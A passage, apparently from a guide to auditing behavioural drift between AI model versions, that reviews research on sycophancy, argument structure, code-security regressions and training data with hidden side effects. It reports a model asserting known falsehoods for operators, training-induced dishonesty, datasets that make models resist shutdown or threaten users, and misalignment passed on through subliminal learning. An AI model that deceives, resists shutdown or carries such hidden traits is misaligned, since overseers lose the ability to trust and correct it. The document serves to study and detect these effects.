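Developers now publish more about this kind of behaviour, but their figures are hard to compare. *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026), a record of the company's published results, reports that these models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. This relative fall does not show how often users still encounter the behaviour. Anthropic has released its testing tool, Petri, so outsiders can run the same kind of audit on other companies' models.

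OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance in its tests for users under 18 and reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases, so their results do not show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

A model may also defer to the operator instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models with system prompts to assert claims it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. An audit that varies only the user's opinion would not detect this change.

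Sycophancy can also build up over a conversation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, held through the API and the chat interface. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded them. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o. But results differed greatly between the API and the chat interface, and the behaviour of one API endpoint reversed completely between tests two months apart. Auditors studying how a model treats its users should therefore include long conversations in the product itself, not just single questions sent through the API.

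## Changes in how arguments are built

An audited model can keep the reference model's topic, wording and conclusion and still argue differently. It may move the conclusion to the end, as in the answers about electric buses. It may also answer fewer objections, leave its reasons unsupported, hedge less, or keep repeating one figure of speech, such as "not X but Y".

Suppose someone asks whether a school should ban phones. The reference model answers:

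The school should ban phones. Phones distract pupils, because alerts interrupt lessons. Parents may need to call, but the office can take messages.

The audited model answers:

Phones distract pupils, and alerts interrupt lessons. The office can take messages when parents need to call. The school should ban phones.

The second answer has 22 words, and 20 of them are also in the first. The answers differ only in "because", "may", "but", "and" and "when". Marking up each clause by the job it does gives a different picture:

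| | Reference model | Audited model |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 1, at the start | 1, at the end |
| Reasons | 2 | 3 |
| Reasons supported by another reason | 1 | 0 |
| Objections conceded | 1 | 0 |
| Replies to objections | 1 | 0 |
| Hedges | 1 | 0 |

The words "the office can take messages" appear in both answers, as a reply to an objection in the first and as one more reason for the ban in the second. The mark-up records this change, which a word count would not, but it depends on judgement. Another reader might decide that the alerts still support the point about distraction in the second answer, even without "because".

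### Patterns over connectives

The shallowest tools look for connectives such as "because", "but" and "therefore". *LLMbench*, which Berry (2026) built for close reading, shows two models' answers side by side and highlights these words. This helps an auditor guess what has changed and then use a script to count that pattern in thousands of answers. However, the word "but" can introduce either a reply to an objection or a plain contrast, and many reasons have no connective.

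*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) studies epanorthosis, a figure of speech in which a speaker returns to a statement to correct, strengthen or soften it, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Boggia searched for "not X but Y" and similar forms in short texts by three sizes of Claude model and in human writing, then compared the rates in seven genres. In speeches, the models used the figure 33.5 times per 10,000 words, 2.2 times the human rate of 14.9. In informal answers to questions, the models' rate was 1.3 and the human rate was 8.2. The other five genres showed no significant difference. The first two differences have p-values of 0.03 and 0.05, so neither would remain significant after correction for seven tests. The human speeches also date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

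The detector's errors matter even more. Boggia checked an Italian version against passages that two people had marked by hand. In model text, 82% of its matches were real corrections. In human text, only 17% were, because people mostly used the same words for ordinary contrast. If those shares held in English, which Boggia did not check, the real rates in speeches would be about 27 and 2.5, a ratio of about 11. In informal answers, the real rates would barely differ, at 1.1 and 1.4. This adjustment also ignores the real cases that the detector missed, which were about half of the total.

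The hand-marking was uncertain too. The two annotators agreed on 66% of labels, but their labels would have matched about 48% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.66 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators settled their disagreements by discussion afterwards, but a kappa of 0.35 suggests that the category needs a clearer definition.

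Measuring the detector's accuracy separately on each set of texts can change the size of a finding. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) compared language-technology papers from 2019 and 2026. Matches for the form "X, not Y" became four times as common. But only 38% of the 2019 matches were real instances, compared with 94% of the 2026 matches, so the actual increase was about tenfold.

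Zamaraeva and colleagues also had successive OpenAI models write papers from the same 200 titles and abstracts, which is close to a drift audit. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, "rather than" rose by about a fifth, from 1.62 to 1.98 uses per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose more than fivefold, from 0.22 to 1.23. An auditor who tracked only "rather than" would have missed most of this change. When GPT-6 Sol revised its papers after a critical review, "rather than" became slightly rarer and "X, not Y" rose further, to 1.77.

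### Grammatical parsing

A grammatical parser is a program that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. An auditor can use these links to calculate features that aren't tied to particular words. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) gives several, including the average distance between linked words, the depth of the tree that the links form, and the number of three-item lists.

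In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) used a parser to count constructions that earlier research had found hard to process, including links between distant words, stacks of three or more nouns, and clauses that leave out "that" ("the book the professor wrote"). The researchers collected chats, coding sessions and essays from up to 14 models. In the essays, all nine of the larger models used rare word pairs more often than students did. They also more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, such as a function that "swallows" an error.

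Longer sentences have longer links, so a model that merely writes longer sentences would seem to have changed its grammar. Clark and colleagues therefore sorted sentences into five length bands, averaged the link length in each, and combined the averages using the same weights for every model. An audit needs this adjustment whenever sentence length has drifted.

Translating each model's text into Japanese and back gave a paraphrase with the same content. In chats and coding sessions, most of the difficult constructions were rarer in the paraphrase, which suggests that the models had used them where alternatives were available. But translation makes any text more ordinary, so this comparison alone can't show that models overuse a construction.

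Two of the study's comparisons matter more for drift. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 measures of difficulty, and in eight cases the confidence intervals did not overlap. Within the Olmo 3 family, the gap between the original text and its paraphrase grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model to the reasoning model.

Clark and colleagues tested a possible cause by using reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to turn event descriptions into sentences, with a penalty for each token. When nothing held the model close to its starting behaviour, it dropped the optional "that" in over 98% of cases. It also dropped "that" in constructions absent from its training, but only one of four unrelated constructions shifted towards the shorter form. With no penalty, runs that differed only in their random seed chose the short form anywhere from 0% to 100% of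 the time. A grammatical change after a single training run may therefore be due to chance alone, so controls need several seeds.

Nobody read the texts in this study, so the claim that they are hard to understand rests on earlier experiments with other sentences. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) found that words in model text were about 6.5% more predictable from their context than words in human text, but the paper still predicted slower reading. A parser like this one works only within single sentences. In the reference model's answer about phones, it would link the alerts to the distraction but would not link either to the ban.

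### Annotation of rhetorical devices

Instead of searching for a form, an annotator can judge what a passage does. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, looked for rhetorical miscalibration, meaning rhetoric stronger than the evidence behind it. The study used 225 argumentative texts: 75 by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by four language models. A language model can do the annotation, and Bakhshi used one. It marked devices such as rhetorical questions and groups of three parallel phrases. It also separated markers of evidence, such as "may" or "according to", from empty hedges, such as calling a question "deeply nuanced" without saying why. The main score combines their rates per sentence:

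divergence = (devices × empty hedges) / (evidence markers + 1)

The models averaged 0.017 and the experts 0.009. The models used groups of three 7.1 times per text, compared with 3.7 for the experts. They also used about twice as many empty hedges as the experts and fewer than half as many rhetorical questions.

The formula gives evidence little weight. The average text had about 0.25 evidence markers per sentence. Doubling that rate would lower the score by only 17%, while doubling the empty hedges would double it. The markers are phrases, so "according to" counts as evidence even when the source is invented. Bakhshi did not formally check the annotations against human coders. The prompts also included instructions to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, so the results don't measure how often models do either unprompted.

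Bakhshi counted explicit revisions such as "or rather" and found that models correct themselves less often than experts do (0.17 times per text against 0.40). Boggia, whose findings seem to contradict this, counted "not X but Y" instead.

A definition can also separate useful cases from useless ones. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y". The first question in its decision tree is whether the correction is false, is confusing or blames someone for a view they do not hold. The next questions are whether the context gives any reason to consider X and whether rejecting X adds anything. For example, "The bottleneck is not the CPU but the disk" is useful to someone who has just bought a faster CPU and seen no improvement, but unnecessary if nobody has mentioned the CPU.

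Five commercial models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. Of 307 uses, 52.8% were correct but unnecessary and 1.3% were defective. A third of the human uses were also unnecessary, though there were only 33 human uses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 assigned the labels, which were then audited. When the same model chose between an answer with the construction and one without it, it favoured the construction as much when the context gave no reason for it as when it did. An auditor should therefore have an LLM judge answer the tree's questions one at a time instead of asking it which answer is better.

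Peng and colleagues also gave the same 1,061 prompts to 12 checkpoints from five families of open models. The construction became more common at all seven training steps they could compare, from base model to supervised fine-tuning and from supervised fine-tuning to DPO. It was very rare to begin with, and ten of the 12 checkpoints still used it less than people did. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that "rather than" did not become more common across the training stages of Tülu 3, one of the same families. Their test used English papers and a different phrase, so a result for one construction may not hold for similar ones.

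### Parsing the whole argument

The most detailed tools try to recover the kind of structure shown in the table about phones. Argument mining labels claims and premises (the reasons offered for a claim) and records which statements support or attack which others. Rhetorical Structure Theory divides a text into clauses and joins them into a tree with relations such as contrast, cause and elaboration. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) describes human writers as building deeper trees than language models. In the phone example, the reference answer backs up one reason with another, while the audited answer gives three reasons that each support the claim directly.

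In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had language models improve human-written arguments and compared the results with the originals on 57 measures. They looked most closely at a version of Llama 3.1. In its rewrites of three drafts of a set of student essays, the average number of premises fell by 4.9, 6.6 and 8.9. The discourse trees also became shallower.

This does not show that the model removed reasons, because the classifier gives each sentence only one label. Merging two premises into one sentence lowers the premise count by one even if both reasons survive. Llama merged sentences 5.5, 6.8 and 7.8 times per essay on those drafts, close to the number of premises that disappeared. Huber and Niklaus suggest merging as an explanation. The essays also became shorter, which leaves less room for a deep tree. An audit should label clauses instead of sentences and compare trees from answers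 of similar length.

Both tools make many mistakes. In its original test, the classifier labelled 77% of sentences correctly, and the discourse parser was 58% accurate. Newer language models can do the same work with less specialised training. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) compared the output of several models with human annotations and found that GPT models did better than Llama and DeepSeek. *GroundWork* (2026) argues that people still need to inspect and correct the extracted structure. Human annotation is also an imperfect standard, and *Annotate Rhetorical Relations with INCEpTION* (2025) describes marking these trees by hand as laborious and subjective.

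### From people to earlier versions

Most of this evidence compares models with people, so it measures overuse rather than drift. A model's arguments can change a lot while becoming more like people's.

| Study | Main comparison | Comparison between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Boggia | Three Claude models with people | None |
| Bakhshi | Four models with people | None |
| Huber and Niklaus | Models' rewrites with human originals | None |
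| Clark and colleagues | Models with people and with paraphrases | Claude Opus 5 with 5.5; three Olmo models |
| Peng and colleagues | Five commercial models with people | Seven training steps in open models |
| Zamaraeva and colleagues | Papers from 2019 with papers from 2026 | Three GPT models; three stages of Tülu 3 |

Any of these methods can serve as a drift audit if the auditor applies it to both models' answers to the prompt bank and divides the audited model's rate by the reference model's rate instead of the human rate. The prompts should not ask for counterarguments, because a model that has stopped raising them unprompted might still do so when asked.

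The auditor must also measure the parser's errors on both models. Suppose each model concedes an objection in half of its answers. The reference model usually does so with "but" or "although", and the parser detects 90% of its concessions. The audited model usually states the objection without a connective, and the parser detects 60%. The audit would then report a fall from 45% to 30%, although the models concede equally often. To correct this, people can label a random sample of answers from each model by hand and estimate the parser's detection rate for each. Dividing each reported figure by the detection rate for that model gives 50% for both.

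## Changes in the code a model writes

An update can also change the code a model writes, and losing two characters may matter more there than a new pet word does in prose. Suppose someone asks for a function that takes money out of an account. The reference model writes:

```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if 0 < amount <= balance:
        balance = balance - amount
    return balance
```

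The audited model writes:

```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount <= balance:
        balance = balance - amount
    return balance
```

Both functions contain the same words in the same order, but the second has no check that the amount is above zero. If someone withdraws −50 from a balance of 100, the first function leaves the balance at 100 and the second raises it to 150.

An auditor can't search for a missing check. Counting how often "0 <" appears would not help much, because a model can write the same check in other ways, such as by returning the balance unchanged whenever the amount is zero or less. Other flaws depend on how values move through a program. A line that opens a file is safe if the file name comes from the program itself but may be dangerous if it comes from a stranger, and the code that determines where the name comes from may be hundreds of lines away.

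### Four ways to compare code

The simplest method is to search the code for text patterns, such as `eval(`, which calls a Python function that runs text as code. This is quick and works even on broken code fragments. It suits changes in style, such as longer comments or more frequent use of a particular variable name. However, a search for `eval(` also matches comments that warn against using it.

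Syntax-tree comparison ignores comments and layout. A parser turns each program into a tree of its parts, such as conditions and comparisons, and a tool compares the trees. For the two functions above, it would report one missing comparison. It would also report a difference between two correct functions that make the same check in different ways, so someone still has to decide which differences matter.

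Static analysis checks code against rules about known flaws without running it. Bandit, a free tool for Python, mostly matches insecure patterns. CodeQL, from GitHub, can also follow a value from where it enters a program to where the program uses it. But what the rules catch still depends on how the code is written. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a CodeQL rule for weak checks on web addresses that caught two insecure programs, missed two others that were only slightly different, and flagged a secure one.

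An alternative is to run each program on attack inputs and check the result. A test for `withdraw` would call it with −50 and require the balance to stay at 100, however the model had written the check. Other tests check whether a program finishes in time or reads memory that it shouldn't. Each CWEval task comes with a secure sample solution that passes every test and an insecure one that works but fails a security test. This pair shows that the task can be done safely and that the test can detect the flaw. However, the method needs code that runs, and it only detects vulnerabilities that someone has written a test for.

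### What static rules miss

Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, gave the coding assistant GitHub Copilot 130 Python prompts, each meant to bring out a particular weakness. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the answers, Bandit found it in 10.77%, and Siddiq and Santos found it in 73.84% when they read the code themselves. They knew what to look for, and the figures are weak evidence about current models or tools, but the gap shows how much such tools can undercount.

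The undercount did not change the ranking in this experiment, since all three methods rated Copilot's code less secure than that of another model, InCoder. But as with the parser that missed concessions, the number of warnings can fall after an update simply because the model writes the same flaws in a form that matches fewer rules.

*Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that GPT-4o and a small Llama model wrote for 424 security-sensitive Python tasks and that neither Bandit nor CodeQL flagged. Some let users run their own database queries. Others compared passwords in a way that could leak information through timing, or opened a console that let users run any Python command without the program calling `eval`. The researchers did not count these cases or confirm that each was exploitable. They call static-analysis results a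 lower bound on the risk, which is safe to assume only if the tools raise few false alarms.

Their results also show that refusals can distort a count of flagged programs. With a minimal system prompt, GPT-4o wrote code for only 86 of the 424 tasks, and Bandit flagged 59 of the programs. With a more detailed prompt, it wrote code for 380 tasks, and Bandit flagged 289. The number of flagged programs rose almost fivefold, but their share of all programs only from 69% to 76%. An update that made a model refuse less often could raise the count in the same way. Auditors should therefore divide the number of flagged programs by the number written, and also compare the models on the tasks that both attempted.

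### The functionality-security gap

A program can avoid every flaw by doing nothing, so a security score means little unless the auditor also checks that the code works. The functionality-security gap combines the two:

gap at k attempts = func@k − func-sec@k

Func@k is the chance that at least one of k programs works, and func-sec@k is the chance that at least one both works and passes the security test. With one attempt, the gap between them is the share of programs that work but are insecure. With 50, it is the share of tasks on which the model produces a working program but no secure one. One attempt measures what a user is likely to get, so a model can score poorly on it and still be able to write a secure solution, which 50 attempts would usually reveal. If 2 of a model's 100 programs for a task are secure, one drawn at random has a 2% chance of being secure, but a random 50 have a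 75% chance of including a secure one.

A change in the gap is easy to misread. The table shows results for one attempt, with two pairs of models from studies that used the CWEval tasks:

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Gap | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 31% | 14% | 17 points | 55% |
| The same, after security training | 15% | 7% | 8 points | 52% |
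| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 38% | 31 points | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% | 28 points | 30% |

CodeLlama's gap halved after training with the SafeCoder method, but mainly because half as many of its programs worked. Earlier evaluations missed this loss because they tested security and functionality on different tasks. The gap hardly changed between the two Gemini models, although the share of working code that was insecure fell by a third. Auditors should report that share, also called the conditional vulnerability rate, together with the gap.

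### How overall improvement hid regressions

The largest study of this kind came from Ruhr University Bochum in October 2026. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 32 models from seven families, with each family represented at three successive stages. The families come from Google and OpenAI, which keep their weights private, and from Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, which publish theirs. Some families also had a smaller, cheaper model at one or more stages. Each model answered each of CWEval's 119 tasks 100 times, for a total of 380,800 programs. The tasks cover 31 types of weakness in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, and the prompts don't ask for secure code.

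In every family, the newest flagship wrote secure, working code more often than the first. The gap also narrowed significantly in every family, at either one attempt or 50, but did not close in any of them. With one attempt, the newest flagships' gaps ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The settings differed slightly because GPT-5 accepts only a temperature of 1 and the other flagships ran at 0.8.

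Progress was also uneven. With 50 attempts, the gap widened at the middle stage by 7.4 points for Qwen, 4.2 for Z.ai and 3.6 for Moonshot, and then narrowed again. Comparing only the first and last versions would not have shown this. The study made 28 such comparisons, and none of these three results would be significant after a Bonferroni correction, though all would be at a false discovery rate of 5%. Qwen's middle model was also a specialised coding model that did not reason before answering, unlike the flagships before and after it.

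A regression in a single type of weakness is even easier to miss. If a model goes from always solving one task securely to never doing so, the gap over 119 tasks widens by only 0.8 points. OpenAI's gap narrowed by 17.5 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, enough to hide several such failures. GPT-4o's working code had no out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory beyond the space set aside for its data, but code from OpenAI's newest models did. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never wrote code open to integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its storage, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate among the newest models.

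Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, had earlier used the same tasks to compare successive GPT, Claude and Llama models, with ten answers per task. They give exact rates for several regressions:

| Weakness | Earlier model | Later model | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds read | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.2 | 0% → 100% |
| Out-of-bounds read | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% → 100% |
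| Text patterns that can take extremely long to match | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.2 | 0% → 75% |
| Unsafe loading of untrusted data | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.2 | 0% → 53% |

Over the same versions, the overall gap at ten attempts narrowed by about 22 points for GPT and 13 for Claude.

Several weaknesses have only one or two tasks in CWEval, so a rate of 100% may mean that a model failed the same task ten times. That is good evidence of a change on the task, but limited evidence about the weakness in general. The Bochum results support the out-of-bounds regression with ten times as many answers from newer OpenAI models, but they come from the same tasks. Cannavale and colleagues' text and heat map also give different rates for GPT-5.2 on another weakness, so their figures need some care.

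Some regressions may be side effects of more ambitious code. Santos de Moura and colleagues read the programs that an attacker could overload and found that those written by earlier models searched for a user's text literally. Programs from the newest Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek flagships treated the text as a regular expression, a pattern that allows more flexible searches. A malicious user can write a pattern that takes so long to match that the program stops responding. A functional test would not penalise this change, and a user might welcome it.

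Testing only the flagship can miss a decline in the cheaper model. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's newest compact model, wrote less secure code than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses with the highest average rates, while the security of the flagship's code stayed roughly the same over the same upgrade.

Not all trackers report progress. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) found that more than 150 models produced secure code on only 55% of tasks on average, and describes this as a ceiling. Veracode uses its own static scanner and different tasks from other trackers, so the results are hard to compare. Its average also combines old and new models, so it can't show whether any one family has improved.

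### Why the language matters

The same weakness can be common in one programming language and rare in another. Across all 32 models in the Bochum study, 73% of the working Go programs for one type of task failed to verify a digital signature properly, compared with 4% of the Python programs. The Python library refuses to verify a signature until the program names the method to use. Python had an 80% rate of unsafe data loading, while JavaScript had none. The Python prompt already imported an unsafe loader, and most programs used it.

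Auditors should compare rates within each programming language, because a change in the mix of languages can look like drift, as can a change in the mix of subjects. Cannavale and colleagues concluded that language made little difference, but they averaged over all weaknesses within each language, which can hide differences that offset each other.

### The choice of library version

Code with no flaws of its own can still import a library version that has them. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models PinTrace, a set of 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow, and asked for a version number beside each imported library. In 37% to 56% of tasks, depending on the model, at least one version had a publicly recorded vulnerability. Reading the program's logic would not reveal the vulnerability, and the program may pass every functional test.

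These figures partly reflect the method, because Wang and colleagues assumed the latest release whenever a model named no version. The most common vulnerable entry, version 6.0.1 of the web framework Django, probably comes from this assumption, because that version is too new for most of the models to have learned about it. An audit should count the versions a model chose separately from those an installer would fill in.

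Successive Qwen models show how this behaviour can drift. Qwen3-235B gave a version for 62% of its library imports, and the newer Qwen3.5-397B did so for 94%. The share of tasks with a vulnerable version hardly changed, at 52% and 50%. The typical version that the newer model chose was only three months more recent, although its training data apparently ran 13 months later. (The models themselves supplied those training dates, so they may be wrong.)

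The request format also matters. GPT-5.4 gave versions for 95% of libraries when it wrote them as comments, but for 6% when it wrote a separate list of requirements. A version that looks safe in May may have a known flaw by June, so auditors should check both models' choices against the same copy of the vulnerability database. Telling models to avoid vulnerable versions lowered the share of affected tasks by about two percentage points at most, while giving them a list of safer versions cut it to between 11% and 28%.

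### A regression check for each update

A team that relies on a model for code could run this check before adopting a new version:

1. **Choose tasks by weakness and language.** Include several for each combination that matters, and keep some back for confirmation. CWEval is a good start, but it has few tasks per weakness. *SECODEPLT* describes a way to make more by altering examples that people have checked. Keep variants of one example together in the analysis.
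2. **Test the tests.** Run the secure and insecure sample solutions first. If the insecure one passes, the test is broken.
3. **Run both versions.** Use the same prompts and settings, and remove formatting marks from the code first, since these made working programs fail in the 2023 ChatGPT study.
4. **Sort the answers.** Each one contains no code, contains code that does not work, works but is insecure, or works and is secure.
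5. **Compare each combination.** Resample whole tasks to get the margin of error, correct for the number of combinations, and repeat any apparent regression on the tasks kept back.
6. **Look beyond the tests.** Check library versions, run a static analyser, and read a random sample of programs from each version that passed everything.

The results might look like this, with invented figures for 100 answers per row from each version:

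| Weakness | Language | Old version: insecure / working | New version: insecure / working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to files outside the allowed folder | Python | 45 / 90 (50%) | 19 / 95 (20%) |
| Access to files outside the allowed folder | C | 40 / 80 (50%) | 27 / 90 (30%) |
| Poor signature checking | Go | 56 / 80 (70%) | 27 / 90 (30%) |
| Out-of-bounds read | C | 4 / 80 (5%) | 36 / 90 (40%) |
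| All | All | 145 / 330 (44%) | 109 / 365 (30%) |

The new version is better overall and in three of the four rows, but a team that writes C has good reason to reject it. The team should decide before the test how large a rise in any one row would block the update, so that gains elsewhere can't offset it. It should also check the absolute rates. In the Bochum study, nearly every model left log files open to forged entries, so a comparison between versions would have shown no drift. The team should keep the insecure programs out of later fine-tuning data, because training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment.

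## Training data whose side effects are hard to see

Checking data before training takes less work than repairing a model afterwards, and it works well when the examples openly show the unwanted behaviour. OpenAI found goblins in its fine-tuning data with a keyword search because the examples contained the word. But the economics answers that changed GPT-4.1's views on crime had passed a keyword filter, a moderation check and a human reading. In harder cases, even a reader who knows that a dataset has a side effect can't tell what it is.

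### Insecure code and general misconduct

Emergent misalignment is the best-known side effect of this kind. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning models on answers containing code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the models also began to give toxic answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

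Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the misconduct, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. A static analyser checks only the code, so it would flag the educational examples as readily as the harmful ones. Auditors therefore need to read each request together with its answer.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists three proposed explanations for such effects. Training may select a different persona, the model may be learning ordinary patterns in the data, or the effect may follow from the geometry of the model's internals. Each explanation suggests a different way to predict side effects, but until recently researchers had only a few dozen known cases to test them on. In one of these cases, fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names led it to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

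### The business training of Claude Opus 4.7

Side effects like these also occur in commercial models. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that it trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents. It found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

The change seems to have hurt Opus 4.8's performance in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 at maximum reasoning effort and $7,971 at high effort, while Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992 and $5,787. Opus 4.8 did not show its predecessor's misaligned behaviour in the simulation, but it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, suspects that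 the same change made the model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. That is plausible, since both problems involve hostile outsiders, but the models may differ in many other ways.

Ye and colleagues cite this case as an example of a dataset that looked like ordinary training data. Anthropic refers to "training environments", which usually means the tasks a model practises on in reinforcement learning. If that is the meaning here, there may have been no finished answers to read beforehand, because the model writes its own during training. An auditor would have had to examine the tasks and the reward signal, then read samples of the model's attempts as training went on. Anthropic did not publish the material or say how much it contributed to the dishonesty, so outsiders can't judge whether a careful reader would have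 foreseen the problem.

### Can anyone predict the side effect?

To test prediction on a larger scale, Ye and colleagues, who work at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, built 6,575 datasets with side effects. Each has about 150 questions and answers. They generated candidates automatically, using several methods that search for, rewrite or select training examples, and judged them by three criteria:

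- **Elicitation:** fine-tuning on the data must make a model show a target behaviour more often. An LLM judge scores each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, and the average must exceed the upper end of the original model's 95% confidence interval.
- **Naturalness:** the data should read like ordinary training data. A judge compares datasets two at a time, and the results give each one a rating, as in chess.
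- **Surprisingness:** a reader should not expect the side effect. Several language models read the data and try to name it, and the more of them fail, the higher the score.

Ye and colleagues applied a cut-off only for elicitation when making the final selection, so the collection also includes datasets with fairly obvious effects. The eight target behaviours include resisting shutdown, threatening the user and speaking like someone from the nineteenth century.

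One dataset contains ordinary help with things like a CV, a trip to Tokyo and a Python script. After training on it, a small Qwen model became more inclined to advise humanity to yield to a superior alien civilisation. The effect was weak. Of the 75 test answers, 14 showed some sign of it, and the average score was 0.095.

Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose the side effect from the list of eight. Four failed an attention check. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets, typically spending 2.6 minutes on each. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same task. Many datasets turned out to cause several of the eight behaviours, so there are two ways to score the predictions:

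| Counted as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour that the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the target behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The first row makes the task look easier than it was. About 67% of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so anyone who always gave that answer would have beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave that answer when it missed the target. The second row is a better measure of skill, and the model's lead there is still large. An earlier paper, *From Data to Behavior* (2026), concluded that neither people nor frontier models could identify such signals effectively. The new results support this conclusion more strongly for people than for models, although Ye and colleagues found that larger models did not always predict better.

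A real audit would be harder than this study, in which the researchers had a list of eight possible effects. Because every dataset they read had at least one of those effects, the study can't show how often people or models would raise a false alarm about harmless data. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to name the effect without a list, none of its four guesses matched the target for 19% of the collection, though some of those guesses may have described other real effects. A model's predictions are most useful as suggestions for the prompt bank. If it predicts that a dataset will make the audited model resist shutdown, the auditor can add questions about shutdown.

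A developer could also train a small model on new data and audit it before training the large one. Ye and colleagues selected their datasets using a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, then fine-tuned five other models on each one. In 72% of cases the side effect appeared in all five, and 82% of the datasets affected a Qwen model eight times as large as the original. But the datasets were selected because they caused side effects in the small model, so these figures don't show how often a small trial would miss an effect that appears only in a larger model. The hardest effects to predict also transferred least, appearing in all five models in 53% of cases, compared with 84% for effects that the auditing models had predicted.

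Some effects also disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. All the datasets were synthetic and far smaller than those developers use, and the tests covered only single replies. Nobody knows how much of a weak effect would survive if 150 such examples were mixed into a million others.

### Subliminal learning

In Ye and colleagues' datasets, a perceptive reader might still find a clue in the wording. Subliminal learning is the passing of a trait from one model to another through data that does not mention the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the standard experiment:

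1. Researchers tell a teacher model in its system prompt that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They delete any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

Cloud and colleagues introduced this experiment in 2025. Gisler, He and Qiu (*You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, 2026) report that in the original study, a teacher model that favoured owls made its students choose owls 48 percentage points more often. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations.

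Filters do catch some traces of a teacher model's preferences. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model that preferred lions continued lists of people's names. An LLM judge that looked for references to lions removed "Lionel" and "Leo" more often than any other names. A student model trained on the remaining names still learned to prefer lions.

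### Why the student can learn from unrelated data

Subliminal learning has mostly appeared when the teacher and student share a base model, and the evidence for transfer between different models is mixed. Egan and colleagues cite a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps to explain why a shared base model matters. If a student starts from the same weights as the teacher, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever those outputs are about.

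A model with only two weights shows how this works. For an input x = (x₁, x₂), its output is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. Both models start with weights of (0, 0). The teacher's weights then change by d = (1, 2), and the second weight carries the trait. Given the input (1, 1), the teacher outputs 3 and the student outputs 0. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each of the student's weights in proportion to the error times the input. With a step size of 0.1, the student moves by 0.1 × 3 × (1, 1) = (0.3, 0.3). It has acquired a little of the trait simply by copying one output. For any input x and step size η, the student's movement Δ satisfies:

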